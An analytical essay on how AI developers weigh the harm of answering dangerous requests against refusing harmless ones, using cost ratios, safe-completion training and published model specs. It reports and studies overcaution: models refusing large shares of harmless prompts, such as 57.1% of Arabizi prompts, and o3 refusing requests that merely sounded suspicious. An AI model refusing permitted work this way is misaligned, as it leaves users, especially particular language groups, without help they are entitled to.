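People disagree about how bad it is to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Choosing a training ratio without discussing these harms doesn't settle the disagreement, because the finished model will still fit one side's judgment better. A decision curve can show whether the disagreement changes which model people would choose. People who think answering a harmful request is anywhere from 200 to 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one can agree on the stricter version of Qwen. Someone who says 20 and someone who says 300 want different models, and no technical method can decide between them.

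The developer's own interests may also affect the number. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts reputational, legal, political and financial harm to the company among the harms a response can do. The goals of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (2025), include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A published figure would be more informative if it separated harm to the company from harm to everyone else.

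The same interests give companies a reason not to publish. A newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer could quote a statement that one dangerous answer is as bad as 500 needless refusals. A company makes some such trade-off even if it doesn't state it, but silence may still be safer for the company. The arguments for stating the trade-off explicitly don't remove this incentive.

The severity of a mistake also varies between requests, even within one category of harm. A developer can partly account for this by dividing the category and multiplying the frequency of each kind of request by the severity of getting it wrong. Suppose 10,000 requests include 1 about weapons, with a severity of 10,000, and 100 for insults, with a severity of 20 each. The other 9,899 are harmless, and refusing any of them has a severity of 1.

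| Kind of request | Number in 10,000 | Cost of one error | Total weight | Share of training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Insults | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 9% |
| Harmless | 9,899 | 1 | 9,899 | 45% |

The single weapons request gets five times as much weight as all the insults together. Using an average harm score would instead weight all 101 harmful requests equally. Weighting by type of request depends on how well the categories reflect harm, since a question about weapons may ask for a historical date or for working instructions.

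A further objection is that the two errors harm different people. A false refusal mainly hurts the person asking, while a miss often hurts someone else. Adding up the harms lets many small ones outweigh a large one, and it ignores who suffers them.

False refusals can be concentrated in one group of users. In the Arabic study, the selected version of Llama refused 22.0% of harmless prompts in the main test but 57.1% of harmless prompts in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters). ALLaM's false refusal rate rose from 16.5% to 43.3%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 18.6% to 11.2%, but the model refused only 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts. The researchers converted the Arabizi prompts from other text, so these rates are only a rough guide to what real users would experience.

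Reporting both error rates for each group would reveal such differences, but the policy with the least total harm could still place most of that harm on one group. A developer who considers that unfair needs a rule that can't be derived from the harm ratio, such as a maximum false refusal rate for any group.

### What if nobody knows the base rate?

Developers can rarely say exactly how many of their users' requests are harmful, but sometimes a rough range is enough. For base rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the stricter Qwen version becomes better than the looser one at a cost ratio between 167 and 1,690, depending on the base rate. The looser version is therefore better for a developer with a cost ratio of 50 throughout this range. With a cost ratio of 500, the choice depends on the base rate, so it may be worth labeling more real requests to estimate that rate.

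Flores and colleagues developed a way to compare classifiers in this situation. For each base rate between a lower and an upper limit, their method corrects the scores, applies the threshold that follows from the costs and calculates the resulting benefit. It then averages these benefits. A developer has to choose the limits, but this is easier than choosing one exact base rate.

Users may also change their behavior in response to the model. Some people will reword blunt requests for dangerous help if the model refuses them, and it may receive more such requests if it becomes known for answering them. Flores and colleagues, like Elkan, assume that the examples within each class look the same when the class becomes more or less common. That assumption may be reasonable for a disease, whose symptoms don't adapt to a classifier, but it is less plausible for people trying to get around one.

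No published estimate of harm solves this problem, and developers have to keep testing with new requests. But if they state the relative harm of the two kinds of error separately from the base rate, instead of leaving both implicit in a training ratio, they can update one without changing the other.

### Do numbers suggest false precision?

A cost ratio of 167 sounds more exact than anyone's moral judgment could be, and the test results behind it are imprecise too. The two Qwen versions differed by 2.9 percentage points on 1,254 harmful prompts. If we treat their results as independent samples, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 points, so the cost ratio at which the stricter version becomes better could be anywhere from about 95 to about 700. Both versions answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably narrow the range.

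Developers could reply by publishing ranges, such as "between 100 and 1,000 false refusals", and reporting whether the choice of model changes within them. Even a tenfold range is often narrow enough to rule out some options. A developer who declines to give a number still has to train on a definite mix or set a definite threshold, so the decision is no less precise.

### Partial answers

Many requests don't require a choice between refusing and fully complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its response would be safe instead of whether to refuse the request. The researchers had found that o3, an earlier model, gave detailed calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded technical, but refused to give them when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

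Under the new method, the model first learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general information without operational details. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives. In the second stage of training, it earns a reward for each response:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

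Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that seriously violates the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A minor or borderline violation gets an intermediate score. A response can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by suggesting a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models with the same amount of safety training, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe as the refusal model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, it was also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

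Part of that last gain comes from the scoring, which gives an outright refusal the lowest helpfulness score. Human reviewers provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

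The remaining violations were also less serious. Among unsafe responses to 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but violations were also milder in the controlled comparison. A cost ratio that counts every violation equally would not reflect this improvement.

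Partial answers are therefore a good reason to abandon a single ratio of refusals to answers. But they still require judgments about harm, and the reward formula includes such a judgment. Suppose a full answer would violate the policy for a share *p* of similar requests, and the model can't tell which ones. If a permitted full answer earns 1 and a violation earns 0, the average reward for answering fully is 1 − *p*. A safe partial answer with helpfulness *h* always earns *h*, so training favors the full answer when *p* is less than 1 − *h*.

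This is the least-cost rule with a cost ratio of *h*/(1 − *h*). A partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 implies a cost ratio of 1, and a score of 0.9 implies a ratio of 9. The partial answer would have to score 0.9999 for the formula to treat a violation as 10,000 times as bad as withholding a full answer. The formula can hardly express extreme costs when the model is uncertain, because no violation can earn less than zero. The mix of training prompts can also still move the threshold, because it affects how often full answers violate the policy.

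Developers can also rate the harm of partial answers. Suppose they rate fully answering a harmful request at 20 and partially answering it at 2. For a harmless request, they rate a partial answer at 0.3 and a refusal at 1. The correct response to either kind of request is rated 0. To minimize expected harm, the model should answer fully when the chance that a request is harmful is below 1.6%, give a partial answer between 1.6% and 26%, and refuse above 26%. If it could only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse above 4.8%. Allowing partial answers would therefore make the model answer fewer low-risk requests in full and refuse fewer doubtful ones.

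### What do developers publish now?

Anthropic's constitution comes close to stating numerical judgments. It suggests imagining that 1,000 users send Claude the same message, because the way Claude responds to one of them is effectively a policy for all of them. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them to harm others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the remaining users is high.

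The least-cost rule turns these statements into cost ratios. Declining when 1 user in 1,000 would cause harm makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false refusal. For 1 in 1 million, it must be at least 999,999 times as bad. Helping when most users have bad intentions implies that a miss is less bad than a false refusal. These ratios vary too widely for a single training ratio to represent them.

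The constitution also applies the exercise to the question of which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of the 1,000 users would probably be curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can explain what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if asked for detailed instructions for making such gases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects and whether they consented, but it doesn't assign numbers to them. It also states that Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse. If other safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the harm from Claude's misses, each miss would do only a tenth as much harm on average, and Claude could use a higher threshold for refusing.

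These judgments can affect the training data without anyone computing a ratio from them. Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and rank responses, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. A request for a dangerous recipe may then become a positive or a contrast example, depending on how the constitution's factors apply to it.

OpenAI's current Model Spec is dated October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganized the document around five values, one of which is minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That description makes harm a consideration but doesn't specify how many false refusals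 a developer should accept to prevent it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that the new version left the company's "red lines" unchanged. In the 2025 version, OpenAI committed to never letting its models facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, child abuse or the creation of biological weapons. If "never" meant that a miss was infinitely bad, the model would have to refuse any request with the slightest chance of contributing to such harm, including many ordinary chemistry questions. Any usable version of the rule has to tolerate some small risk, and the size of that risk implies a finite ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a needless refusal.

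Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little guidance exists for writing model specs, although developers around the world have begun to publish them.

Developers could use worked examples to convey how serious different harms are without assigning a number to each. OpenAI explained in 2025 that specific instructions can show how to balance goals whose relative importance is hard to express. But Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples don't help with difficult cases because several considerations already settle the answer.

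The same criticism applies to using examples as evidence of how bad each error is. Refusing a request that 60% of senders would misuse implies only that a miss is at least two-thirds as bad as a false refusal, which few people would dispute. Suppose a developer instead published two example requests with similar potential for harm, one refused that 1 in 1,000 senders would misuse and one answered that 1 in 5,000 would misuse. Readers could infer that the developer considers a miss between 999 and 4,999 times as bad as a false refusal.
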